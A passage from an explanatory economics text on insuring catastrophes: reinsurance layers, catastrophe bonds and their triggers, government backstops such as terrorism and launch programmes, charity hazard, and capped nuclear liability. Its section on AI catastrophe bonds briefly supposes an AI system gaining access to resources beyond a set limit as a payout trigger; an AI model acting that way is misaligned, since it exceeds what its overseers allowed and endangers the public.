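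Some economists think "uninsurable" usually means uninsurable at a price customers will pay. Jaffee and Russell come close to this view. They see no obvious reason why private insurers could not cover catastrophes if they were free to charge enough and could raise capital after a loss.

They point out that private cover for each major type of catastrophe in America was once easy to buy, often very cheaply, and disappeared just after a disaster. Flood cover vanished after the Mississippi floods of 1927, hurricane cover in Florida after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and earthquake cover in California after the Northridge earthquake in 1994. They consider the withdrawals something of a panic, since a disaster seldom makes the next one much more likely. One would expect insurers to raise premiums rather than stop selling cover.

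In some places, though, insurers could not raise premiums freely. After the Northridge earthquake, 93% of insurers in California stopped selling home insurance or strictly limited it, according to Reimer's summary of the 1997 article *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risk*. State law required them to offer earthquake cover to anyone who bought a home policy, and the state had to approve their rates. In Florida, Hurricane Andrew wiped out about ten years of insurers' earnings, and four hurricanes in 2004 wiped out another eleven years' worth. Jaffee and Russell cite these figures as a sign that premiums had been too low, which supports the view that price was the problem.

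Jaffee and Russell also doubt that shareholders punish insurers for covering catastrophes. Insurers' share prices rose after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, perhaps because investors expected higher premiums. This suggests that investors tolerate losses an insurer can survive, but it is weak evidence of how they would react to a loss that used up most of an insurer's capital.

To test whether price is the obstacle, suppose each customer in the example of 10,000 policies owns $1 million and could lose all of it, and that satisfaction again rises with the square root of wealth. Each would pay at most $19,900 for full cover, about twice the expected loss. An insurer that covers only this group and needs $89,200 per policy will sell nothing.

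Suppose the insurer covers eight such groups, each exposed to a different, independent disaster. The chance of two disasters in one year is less than 0.3%, so capital for one is enough to meet the 1-in-200 standard. Dividing the cost of that capital among eight groups lowers the premium to about $19,200, which customers will pay. A risk that is uninsurable on its own can therefore become insurable alongside unrelated risks. Reinsurers use the same principle when they cover both Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes.

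Prices have not fallen as far as this reasoning suggests. Froot (2001), in *The market for catastrophe risk*, found that most insurers bought little reinsurance against the largest disasters and that this reinsurance was expensive relative to expected losses. Froot considered eight explanations and found a restricted supply of capital the most convincing.

The record of cyber insurance partly supports both sides. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. Trout takes this as evidence that they were pricing large attacks well, but adds that their profits also depended on exclusions and low limits. Other insurers also bore some of the cost. NotPetya caused about $3 billion of insured losses, and Merck claimed nearly half of that from its property insurers.

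Insurers have recently begun to sell some of the cover they had excluded. In April 2026 Canopius launched a policy for state-backed cyberattacks that form part of a physical conflict or seriously disrupt a country. It offers the policy on a "limited basis", to customers whose main cyber policy it leads (InsuranceERM, *Canopius brings out cyber war product*, 2026). A related product for American power, gas and water companies followed in July, with limits on both what each customer can receive and what the insurers will pay in total (Recamara, *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*, 2026).

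These products show that insurers will cover cyber war in small amounts. Capping total payments protects the insurer, but it does not make each dollar of cover cheaper. Suppose the insurer of 10,000 policies whose losses always occur together caps its total payments at $500 million. It needs much less capital, but each customer receives only $50,000 after a disaster. The premium is about $4,460, still nearly nine times the expected payment of $500.

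How much more cyber risk the market could carry depends on the size of the attack. Trout cites a 2023 estimate that an attack expected once in 250 years would cost US insurers $30 billion, about 4% of the world's reinsurance capital. The market could afford that, although existing limits and exclusions help keep the figure down. But the reinsurer Swiss Re considers extreme cyber losses to be beyond private capacity by definition, according to *Swiss Re: Extreme Cyber Accumulation Is Too Big For Private Capital* (Hinton, 2026). This definition doesn't show how likely such losses are, and Swiss Re has an interest in governments covering the worst of them.

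Some losses exceed the capital insurers hold, whatever premium they charge. In 2020 an American insurers' trade group estimated that pandemic closures were costing small businesses between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. The group was arguing against making insurers pay, so it had reason to choose a high figure. The industry had about $800 billion of capital for all its home, car and business policies, and on that estimate the closures would have used it up in two or three months. Insurers could not have covered the shortfall by spreading the risk across countries, because the pandemic had closed businesses in nearly all of them at the same time.

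## Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

An insurer that holds more correlated risk than its capital can cover may pass some of it to reinsurers. The reinsurance contract usually covers a *layer*, meaning the part of a loss between two stated amounts.

Froot's *The market for catastrophe risk* describes the five layers of hurricane cover held in 1997 by USAA, an insurer of American military officers and their families. Suppose a hurricane that year had done $1.6 billion of damage to homes USAA insured in Florida. The homeowners might have borne $100 million of this through their deductibles, the amounts customers must pay before their cover begins. USAA would have owed the other $1.5 billion and shared it as follows.

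| Part of USAA's loss ($ million) | Who shares it | Their share | They pay ($ million) | USAA pays ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–125 | Nobody | 0% | 0 | 125 |
| 125–450 | Florida's state hurricane fund | 90% | 292.5 | 32.5 |
| 450–600 | Reinsurers | 90% | 135 | 15 |
| 600–800 | Reinsurers | 75% | 150 | 50 |
| 800–1,000 | Reinsurers | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| 1,000–1,500 | Bondholders | 80% | 400 | 100 |
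| Total | | | 1,097.5 | 402.5 |

The $125 million at the bottom is USAA's *retention*. USAA also keeps a slice of every layer above it, which gives it a reason to keep checking claims carefully. Its cover stopped at $1.5 billion, so if a hurricane had cost it $2.5 billion, it would have had to pay about $1.4 billion itself.

### How much the market can pay

Global reinsurance capital reached a record $800 billion in mid-2026, according to Aon figures reported in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). Of this, $144.5 billion was *alternative capital*, money that pension funds, hedge funds and other outside investors commit directly to covering insured losses. Catastrophe bonds are the best-known form. In late November 2026, $67.6 billion of them were outstanding, according to the running tally on the trade website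 Artemis (*Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*).

Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the costliest disaster insurers have faced, would cost them roughly $100 billion at today's prices. Reinsurers hold about eight times that in capital. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 cost insurers $40 billion, a record for wildfire, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Reinsurers bear only part of such losses. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* reports that a sample of large reinsurers budgeted about $21 billion for catastrophes in 2026, which corresponds to about $105 billion in losses across the insurance industry.

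The market could absorb any natural disaster on record, but any one buyer can get far less. The $67.6 billion is split among separate bonds, and money that backs a bond for Japanese earthquakes cannot pay for a Florida hurricane. In the second quarter of 2026, the average deal was $236 million and the largest, for the insurer State Farm, was $1.5 billion, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). A company whose plant could do $10 billion of harm would need nearly seven bonds as large as State Farm's.

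### How a catastrophe bond works

Investors in a catastrophe bond lose principal if a defined disaster occurs. An early catastrophe bond provided the top layer of USAA's reinsurance. The issuer, Residential Re, was registered in the Cayman Islands and had no other business. In return for a $24 million premium, it promised to cover 80% of USAA's losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion from a single hurricane of Category 3 or stronger during the next year. It raised money from investors and set aside $400 million as collateral, the most it might have to pay.

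Investors received a coupon of a standard market interest rate plus a *spread* of 5.76% a year for taking the hurricane risk. If no hurricane met the conditions, they would get their principal back. If a hurricane cost USAA $1.25 billion, Residential Re would pay it $200 million, half the collateral, and at $1.5 billion it would pay out all of the collateral. USAA could delay repayment by six months while it added up its claims. No hurricane met the conditions, and the investors got their principal back.

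Because a catastrophe bond is fully funded in advance, it removes the danger that the reinsurer will itself be judgment-proof after a disaster. A traditional reinsurer promises more in total than it holds, and could default in a sufficiently bad year. But each dollar of a bond's collateral can back only one promise, whereas a reinsurer can use the same capital to back several unrelated ones. Bonds compensate by reaching investors for whom a hurricane is a small risk, almost unrelated to the stock market.

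The bonds sold in the second quarter of 2026 paid an average spread of 6.63%, which Artemis reports was 3.74 percentage points above the expected loss. The expected loss was therefore 2.89% of principal a year. If an insurer buys $200 million of cover for three years on these terms, and the disaster would wipe out the entire principal, the chance of that loss is 2.89% a year, or about once in 35 years.

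The insurer pays the investors a spread of $13.3 million a year and gets back an average of $5.8 million a year. The $7.5 million difference is the investors' expected annual profit on top of ordinary interest. In exchange, they accept an 8.4% chance of losing all $200 million during the three years. The spread is 2.29 times the expected loss, a ratio called the *multiple*.

These prices are low by recent standards, and they fell further in the autumn. Spreads in October were the lowest since 2017, according to *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* (Evans, 2026). Luck has helped, because the year's Atlantic hurricane season was the quietest since 1983, according to *Cat bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026* (Willard, 2026). Investors have therefore kept money they might otherwise have lost, and can put it into new bonds.

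### Paying for losses or for a measured event

Residential Re's bond had an *indemnity trigger*, meaning the payout depended on USAA's own losses. Bonds of this kind raised 81% of the money in the second quarter of 2026. Another 15% came from bonds whose payouts depended on the whole insurance industry's losses. Only about 3% came from bonds with a *parametric trigger*, a physical measurement such as wind speed or earthquake strength.

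An indemnity trigger matches the payment to the loss, but it can be slow and it creates moral hazard. Once an insurer's losses reach the layer that the bond covers, the insurer has less reason to resist inflated claims, because investors are paying most of them. A parametric trigger can pay as soon as the measurements are available, and it preserves the incentive to limit damage. If a bond pays $200 million whenever the wind reaches a certain speed, an owner who has strengthened the roofs collects the same amount and keeps all the savings from the reduced damage.

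The weakness of a parametric trigger is *basis risk*, the chance that the payment will not match the loss. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage in Jamaica in July 2024, but its recorded air pressure was not low enough to trigger the government's $150 million bond, which paid nothing. The much stronger Hurricane Melissa triggered the bond in October 2025, and it paid in full. Jamaica evidently considered the bond worthwhile, because it bought $200 million of new cover in May 2026.

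### Froot's two puzzles

USAA's arrangements fit both patterns that Froot found across the market, where insurers had little cover for the worst disasters and paid high prices for it. For a disaster that cost the industry $8 billion, which had about a 9% chance of happening each year, reinsurance paid less than 30 cents of each further dollar of loss. In theory, insurers should reinsure the worst losses first, because those are the losses that could cripple them. The spread on Residential Re's 1997 bond was 5.76%, which was 9.1 times the 0.63% loss that modellers expected.

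Three of the eight explanations that Froot considered would reduce demand for reinsurance: state limits on what insurers may charge, the hope of government aid, and people's tendency to ignore unlikely dangers. Weak demand could explain why insurers bought so little reinsurance, but not its high price. Moral hazard fitted poorly because it should raise prices most in the lowest layers, where claims are common, but the markup was greatest in the highest layers. Brokers' fees were too small to matter. The idea that a reinsurance company is a costly way to hold the risk was more plausible. Shares of Bermuda reinsurers rose and fell with the stock market, even though hurricanes are unrelated to it, and shareholders expect a higher return on such shares.

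Froot found a shortage of capital and the market power of the large reinsurers the two most convincing explanations. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the insurers most exposed to hurricanes faced the steepest price rises and cut their reinsurance cover the most. If they had only learned that hurricanes were more dangerous than they had thought, they should have wanted more cover. They bought less at a higher price, which suggests that supply had shrunk. *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (1999) reached the same conclusion from 25 years of contracts.

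The evidence for market power is more anecdotal. In 1996 California's public earthquake insurer was about to issue a large catastrophe bond when a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway offered to provide the cover for less. Its price was still 6.3 times the expected loss, and Berkshire's stock market value rose by almost $300 million on the news. Reinsurance prices fell sharply in 1998, when bonds supplied at most a few percent of the market. Froot suspected that the prospect of competition from bonds had lowered prices.

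Since then the shortage of capital has eased and prices have fallen, which is consistent with this account. Bloomberg's *Surge in Hedge Fund Money Transforms an Old Insurance Market* (2026) reports that outside investors' money in the market grew by 18% in 2025. The average multiple of 2.29 is well below Residential Re's 9.1. It is also slightly below the 2.69 that Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul found across about 250 bonds, according to Strategic Risk's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss*.

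The comparison with Residential Re exaggerates the improvement, though, because its bond covered an unusually remote risk, and bonds pay higher multiples of expected loss when the risk is more remote. Some bonds sold in the second quarter of 2026 with an expected loss below 1% still paid more than ten times that loss. Shortages also recur. The average multiple rose from 2.23 in the second quarter of 2021 to 4.82 two years later, after Hurricane Ian had cost insurers more than $50 billion and rising interest rates had cut the value of reinsurers' investments.

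Reinsurers' market power is harder to judge. Jimenez-Sanchez reports that reinsurers earned an average annualised return on equity of 15.5% in the first half of 2026, while Aon's *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026) estimates that their shareholders require 8–10%. Returns that high could mean weak competition, but a period with few disasters would also produce them. The double-digit price cuts of 2026 suggest that reinsurers are competing.

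There is still little cover for the most extreme losses. Aon notes that American insurers used some of their savings in 2026 to buy more protection at the top of their reinsurance programmes. But only 6% of the money raised from catastrophe bonds in the second quarter went to risks with an expected loss below 1%, the range that would include a catastrophe expected less than once a century.

### Disasters that people cause

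A company that buys cover for its own accidents influences how likely they are, and it may be the first to run that kind of plant, which would leave modellers with no earlier accidents at similar plants to study. Hurricane cover avoids both problems, because buyers cannot influence whether a hurricane forms and modellers have more than a century of storms to study.

In August 2018 the utility PG&E used a catastrophe bond to obtain $200 million of cover for fires that its equipment might start. The Camp Fire broke out three months later, and the investors lost their whole investment. The payout was protected from PG&E's bankruptcy, but it was less than 1% of the $30 billion that the company thought it might owe. The bond can have done little to deter negligence, because investors could not inspect thousands of miles of power lines. A bond's price is also largely settled on the day of sale,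 so neglecting a tower afterwards would have cost PG&E almost nothing in higher premiums.

A catastrophe bond can be designed to reward care. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, describes a $600 million bond that encourages a North Carolina property insurer to support work that reduces storm damage in advance. It was the first such bond to succeed, after several failed attempts. Stronger roofs are easy to count, and engineers know roughly how much damage they prevent.

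Cyber bonds avoid part of the moral hazard because the buyer of the protection is usually an insurer with thousands of customers, none of which can cause a worldwide attack through its own carelessness. The London insurer Beazley arranged the first cyber bond, for $45 million, in January 2023. A $200 million bond in its PoleStar Re series was among the latest deals listed on Artemis in November 2026. A private deal has also covered failures of cloud computing services, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond momentum persists in Q1 2026* (2026).

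Investors in cyber catastrophe bonds must rely on models that have not been tested against a large loss. Even when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, no single insurer lost enough to trigger a bond. The worst cyberattacks might also bring down share prices, and the bonds would then lose their main attraction, which is that their returns are largely unrelated to the stock market.

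Pandemic bonds show how hard it is to write a trigger for an unfamiliar disaster. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of them to fund emergency aid for poor countries. The terms excluded small outbreaks by requiring a certain number of deaths, spread across more than one country, and a wait of twelve weeks from the start of the outbreak. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, almost all of them in that country, so the bonds paid nothing.

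Covid-19 met the bonds' payout terms in April 2020, eleven weeks after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The bonds and some related contracts paid about $196 million to 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each. Money helps most early in an epidemic, when it might still contain the disease, but the rules that protected investors from false alarms delayed the payout. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second bond issue.

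### A proposal for AI

Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for developers of advanced AI. Each developer would buy cover through a special company, as USAA did. The bond's coupon would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. Regulators could make the cover a condition of a licence.

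Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a coupon of 10–14%. The coupon is therefore five to seven times the expected loss, and this multiple, the market's usual measure, is two or three times the 2026 average. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide between $350 million and $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil regard this as a starting point and think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years.

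Investors can reasonably demand a high multiple of the expected loss when data are thin. With a 12% coupon and an estimated expected loss of 2%, they would break even if the true expected loss were six times the estimate, compared with only 2.3 times for the average bond in 2026. But a developer that believes the 2% estimate would think the policy cost six times what it was worth, and would be unlikely to buy it unless the law required it.

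The effect on safety would probably be small at first. On $100 million of cover, a developer that improved its score enough to cut its coupon from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year. Reti and Weil say that leading developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. The developer would also earn the saving by improving whatever the index measured, and nobody can yet calculate how much a given safety practice reduces the chance of a catastrophe, in the way engineers can calculate the benefit of a stronger roof. The outside audits that the index requires might do more for safety than the surcharge.

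Reti and Weil consider three triggers. Court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow. A measured event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources beyond a set limit, would be faster, but someone would have to specify in advance which events indicate a catastrophe, as the World Bank had to for epidemics. The evidence might also be in the developer's own records, whereas Jamaica does not control the air-pressure readings. A trigger based on losses across the AI industry would avoid disputes over whose system was responsible, but it would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. They suggest a combination in which a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it. This would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the court's decision.

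They also concede that a disaster large enough to trigger the bonds would probably cause AI shares to fall, so investors would lose on both. They suggest that investors could bet against technology shares while holding the bonds. That bet would lose money whenever the shares rose, so investors would want a higher coupon to compensate.

Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. The history of USAA's bond suggests that a lack of buyers could instead reflect unfamiliarity and unsettled rules. Its bankers failed to complete the deal in time for the 1996 hurricane season because few investors understood it, rating agencies had no criteria for it, and regulators had not yet agreed that buying the notes did not amount to selling insurance without a licence. A year later, investors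 asked for about three times as many notes as were on sale.

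## Government backstops and losses beyond any payer

An insurer that covers a rare disaster needs the money before the disaster happens. A government can raise the money afterwards by taxing future income and by borrowing against taxes that the next generation will pay. It can also make everyone contribute, so low-risk people cannot drop out and leave only high-risk people in the pool.

### How spreading a risk makes it cheap

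Arrow and Lind (1970) argued that if a government spreads a project's risk over enough taxpayers, the total cost of bearing that risk becomes negligible, so the government can judge the project by its average outcome. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes them as stressing that this result comes from dividing each risk among many people. The result does not require pooling many separate risks, as insurance does.

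Suppose 300 million people each earn $100,000 a year, and their satisfaction rises with the square root of their income. Each year there is a 1% chance of a $30 billion disaster, so the average loss is $300 million a year. If the whole loss fell on 300,000 people, each would lose a year's income, and together they would pay up to $597 million a year for full cover. The extra $297 million a year is the cost of bearing the risk. If all 300 million people shared the loss, each would lose $100, and the extra would fall to about $74,000 a year in total.

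The total cost of bearing a risk falls as more people share it, because each person's cost of bearing a small risk depends on the square of their share. If the whole loss has variance σ² and n people share it equally, each would pay about ½Aσ²/n² to remove the uncertainty, where A measures how much they dislike risk. Multiplying by n gives a total of about ½Aσ²/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

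The Arrow-Lind theorem assumes that each share is small and that the loss is unrelated to people's other income. The government must also share out the loss, since victims who get no help still bear a concentrated loss. *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, by Foldes and Rees, criticised Arrow and Lind for leaving some of their assumptions about the public sector implicit.

A disaster that is large relative to national income violates the first assumption, no matter how many taxpayers there are. The table shows what happens in the same country when everyone shares the loss equally.

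| Loss | Share of national income | Average cost per person per year | Most each person would pay for full cover | Extra cost of bearing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.1% | $1 | $1.00 | 0.02% |
| $3 trillion | 10% | $100 | $103 | 2.6% |
| $15 trillion | 50% | $500 | $585 | 17% |
| $27 trillion | 90% | $900 | $1,363 | 51% |

The square root is a fairly mild assumption. If satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income, another common assumption, the last figure would be about 150%. A larger population would not help against a pandemic or a war, because the loss would grow with the number of people.

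### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before September 11, 2001, American commercial insurance policies generally did not exclude terrorism. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers bore about two thirds of it. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism. Congress feared that this would delay construction, and in 2002 it created a federal backstop, a public promise to pay losses above what private parties cover.

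The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes the current rules. Insurers must offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on much the same terms as cover for other losses, but the programme does not set the price and customers may decline. The federal government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums for those kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses.

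For example, an insurer with $5 billion of premiums and $6 billion of claims would pay the first $1 billion and a fifth of the other $5 billion, for a total of $2 billion. The Treasury would pay the remaining $4 billion. Neither insurers nor the Treasury has to pay for total insured losses above $100 billion a year, so if attacks caused $150 billion of insured losses, policyholders would be left with $50 billion.

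The government's share could be smaller than these rules suggest. Eligible premiums were $327 billion in 2025, so insurers' deductibles total about $65 billion. If a $100 billion loss fell on insurers in proportion to their premiums, the government would pay about $28 billion, and more if the loss fell on only a few insurers.

If the insurers' own payments total less than a threshold ($58.7 billion for 2026), the Treasury must also recover 140% of what it spends. In the single-insurer example, it would collect $5.6 billion through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. For all but the largest attacks, the programme therefore works more like a loan than a gift, though all commercial policyholders repay it. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, so an insurer whose customers own likely targets pays no more for federal protection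 than other insurers do.

No attack has ever triggered the programme (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), so nobody knows how well it would pay. But it seems to keep terrorism cover available. When the programme briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had prepared took effect automatically and made such cover effectively unavailable, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office.

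Congress authorised the programme for three years and has since renewed it four times. It now expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373–15 to extend it through 2034. Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026) reports that the House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029. The Senate passed a different extension on September 28, so lawmakers still had to agree on one version.

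### Rocket launches

The American government also backstops private rocket launches. Two international treaties already make it liable to other countries for damage from objects launched from the United States, even if a private company launched them.

A 1988 law divides the cost of a commercial space launch accident into layers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the launch company must insure against the "maximum probable loss", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates for each launch, or show it can pay that amount itself. The company never needs more than $500 million of cover for harm to outsiders. The government may then pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today.

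That promise still depends on Congress providing the money. The U.S. Code's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* requires the President to send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days after a court finds that claims may exceed the required insurance. The government does not pay for harm from a company's wilful misconduct. The arrangement covers only licences for which the government receives a complete application by September 30, 2028.

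FAA rules aim to set the required insurance high enough that losses to outsiders exceed it in fewer than one launch in ten million. If the calculation is right, the federal promise costs taxpayers an average of less than $400 a launch. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that one of the FAA's two tools could give misleading figures for some launches. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* reported in 2012 that no claim by an outsider had ever exceeded a company's insurance. China, France and Russia had promised unlimited cover, which was also untested.

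### Charity hazard

A government may end up covering losses it never promised to cover, because voters seldom let it abandon disaster victims. People who expect this aid may buy less insurance and take less care, an effect economists call *charity hazard*.

Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of $100,000 in flood damage. Raising the house would prevent the damage and cost the equivalent of $700 a year, which is worthwhile because the expected damage is $1,000 a year. If the owner expects $60,000 of public aid after a flood, raising the house saves her only $400 a year, so she doesn't do it. Full insurance at a fair premium of $1,000 a year is also a bad deal for her if the aid shrinks by whatever the insurer pays. Most of her premium would then protect taxpayers, just as most of a judgment-proof firm's premium protects its victims.

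Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, compared American households' purchases of flood insurance between 2000 and 2011 with federal grants and loans to disaster victims. In an earlier version of the study, each extra $1,000 in a ZIP code's average grant reduced average demand for cover by up to $6,000, according to the R Street Institute's *Wharton study finds disaster aid displaces property insurance*. Although this reduction is large relative to the grant, it is small relative to the cover available, which is up to $250,000 for a house under the federal flood programme.

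*Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found, by contrast, that counties receiving federal payouts had 5.2% more flood policies the next year. This does not rule out charity hazard, the tendency to insure less when expecting aid, because a recent flood also reminds people of the danger, and recipients of federal aid in flood zones often have to buy insurance afterwards. Aid could therefore lead more people to buy policies while reducing how much cover each buys.

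Charity hazard may affect governments too. Paul Raschky and Manijeh Schwindt studied 5,089 natural disasters in 81 developing countries and found that past foreign aid weakened recipients' incentives to protect themselves, according to the Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian organisation, generally opposes such public spending, but the finding is consistent with charity hazard.

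### The state as insurer of last resort

The expectation of rescue is also an argument for a formal scheme. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that a government cannot credibly refuse to help after a major disaster, so it already insures dangerous industries without charging them. A formal scheme could at least charge a premium and give companies a reason to reduce the risk. A backstop might also prevent further damage. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that an AI disaster causing $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Several contributors to that paper work for insurers or insurance brokers, which would benefit from a backstop.

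Under Trout's 2024 scheme, developers that train AI models above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover their liability for disasters. The fee would depend on the risk, as estimated in a regular survey of independent experts and the developers. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. Trout acknowledges that this method needs more testing. Even if every answer were honest, the experts could all be wrong about a disaster that has never happened.

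*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the objection that state-backed compensation leaves the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. How far this is true depends on where the state's cover begins and what the state charges for it.

A government backstop makes accidents more likely if it starts below what the firm could pay. In the earlier example, a firm worth $500 million runs a plant that could do $10 billion of harm. If the state pays only what the firm cannot, the firm still stands to lose everything, so it still spends $1.6 million a year on care. If the state pays everything above $100 million, the firm spends nothing on care, and the yearly chance of an accident rises from 0.2% to 1%.

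Government cover that starts at a higher level of loss can still be a subsidy. At a 0.2% annual chance of an accident, promising to pay the last $9.5 billion costs the state an average of $19 million a year. A flat fee would recover some of that money without making the firm more careful. If the fee instead equalled the state's expected cost at the firm's actual level of care, the firm would spend the efficient $4.6 million on care, which would lower its fee to $950,000. In 2025, Trout similarly distinguished schemes that work like a tax on risk from schemes that create severe moral hazard. Existing programmes have not come close to such pricing. American nuclear operators, for example, paid for federal cover according to a plant's maximum power, regardless of how safely they ran it.

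### Losses that nobody can repay

Some disasters would cause losses too large for even a national government to cover. US agencies assess safety rules using the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 is $13.7 million, which implies that a typical person would pay $1,370 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying.

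If 1% of the American population died, about 3.4 million people, the loss at $13.7 million per death would be about $47 trillion. That is nearly one and a half times the country's output for 2026, so the government could not pay it in a year even if it took everything the country produced. About 2.4 million deaths, or 0.7% of the population, would match a year's output.

Courts usually award far less for each death than the official value used to calculate the $47 trillion. That value is also derived from small risks and becomes unreliable for large ones. It implies that people would pay $137,000 each to avoid a 1% chance of death, when annual output per person is about $95,000. But even a tenth of the total would be almost six times the capital of the world's reinsurers. Covid-19 killed roughly 1.2 million Americans, a loss of about $16 trillion at the official value, and their families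 received far less than that in compensation.

A country can survive a loss larger than its economy if outsiders help. In 2017 Hurricane Maria caused damage in Dominica worth more than twice the island's annual output, and foreign governments and lenders helped pay for rebuilding. If every country suffered such a loss at once, there would be no outsiders to help.

Compensation moves resources from people who have them to people who have lost them. A village of ten households can tax all ten to rebuild one burned house, but if all ten houses burn down, the tax takes from each household what it gives back. The village could still help a family with injured children at the expense of luckier neighbours, but it could not fully compensate everyone, and no transfer can compensate the dead. Borrowing from future generations works only if they can repay, and a disaster that permanently damaged the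 economy would harm them too.

Extinction would leave no one to pay, claim or award damages, so the threat of damages would not deter anyone from risking it. Trout notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against such risks. A company's owners would still want to avoid their own deaths, but those are a small part of the harm. If a project had a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing every American, an owner who valued her life at the official figure would pay $137 a year to remove the danger to herself. The same calculation for all Americans gives about $47 billion a year, not counting foreigners or people not yet born.

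That $47 billion is only about 0.14% of the country's output, so people alive today could afford to prevent a loss that nobody could repay. The government could therefore still deter the risk even where compensation is impossible, but only by acting in advance, either charging for the risk or forbidding the project. It would have to rely on an estimate of the danger that it could not correct using later claims.

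## Nuclear power: capped liability and pooled insurance

In the mid-1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but the companies feared what an accident could cost them. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers had joined together to offer $60 million of cover, less than a hundredth of that.

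Reactor makers told Congress that they would leave the industry unless the law limited their liability. Only large companies could design reactors, and General Electric and Westinghouse had valuable businesses that one accident might have destroyed, unlike Shavell's judgment-proof utility, which builds its nuclear plant because it has so little to lose. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) describes the law's two aims as making sure there was money for victims and removing a barrier to private investment.

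The Act capped liability for one accident at $560 million. Private insurers covered the first $60 million and the federal government promised the other $500 million. Operators paid the government a yearly fee for this promise, $90,000 for a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat.

Most of the evidence that private companies would not have built reactors without a cap comes from companies that wanted one. For example, *Capping Environmental Liability* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes) quotes a vice-president of a Canadian utility who called Canada's cap a prerequisite for the utility's decision to build a reactor. It is plausible that private investors needed a cap, but countries could build reactors without them, as Britain and France did through state-owned bodies.

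### The layers of cover today

In 1975 Congress began replacing the federal promise with *retrospective premiums*, which members of a pool pay only after an accident. By 1982 the pool had enough reactors to take over the government's share for large plants. The table shows the current arrangement, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
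|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge, if needed | The same owners | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.3 billion |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount |

The average premium for the site insurance was about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3% of the cover, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors. The pool includes 95 reactors, one of which has closed.

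The cover protects anyone who might be legally responsible for an accident, including the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. Victims bring their claims in a single federal court. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defences, so victims need not prove that it was careless.

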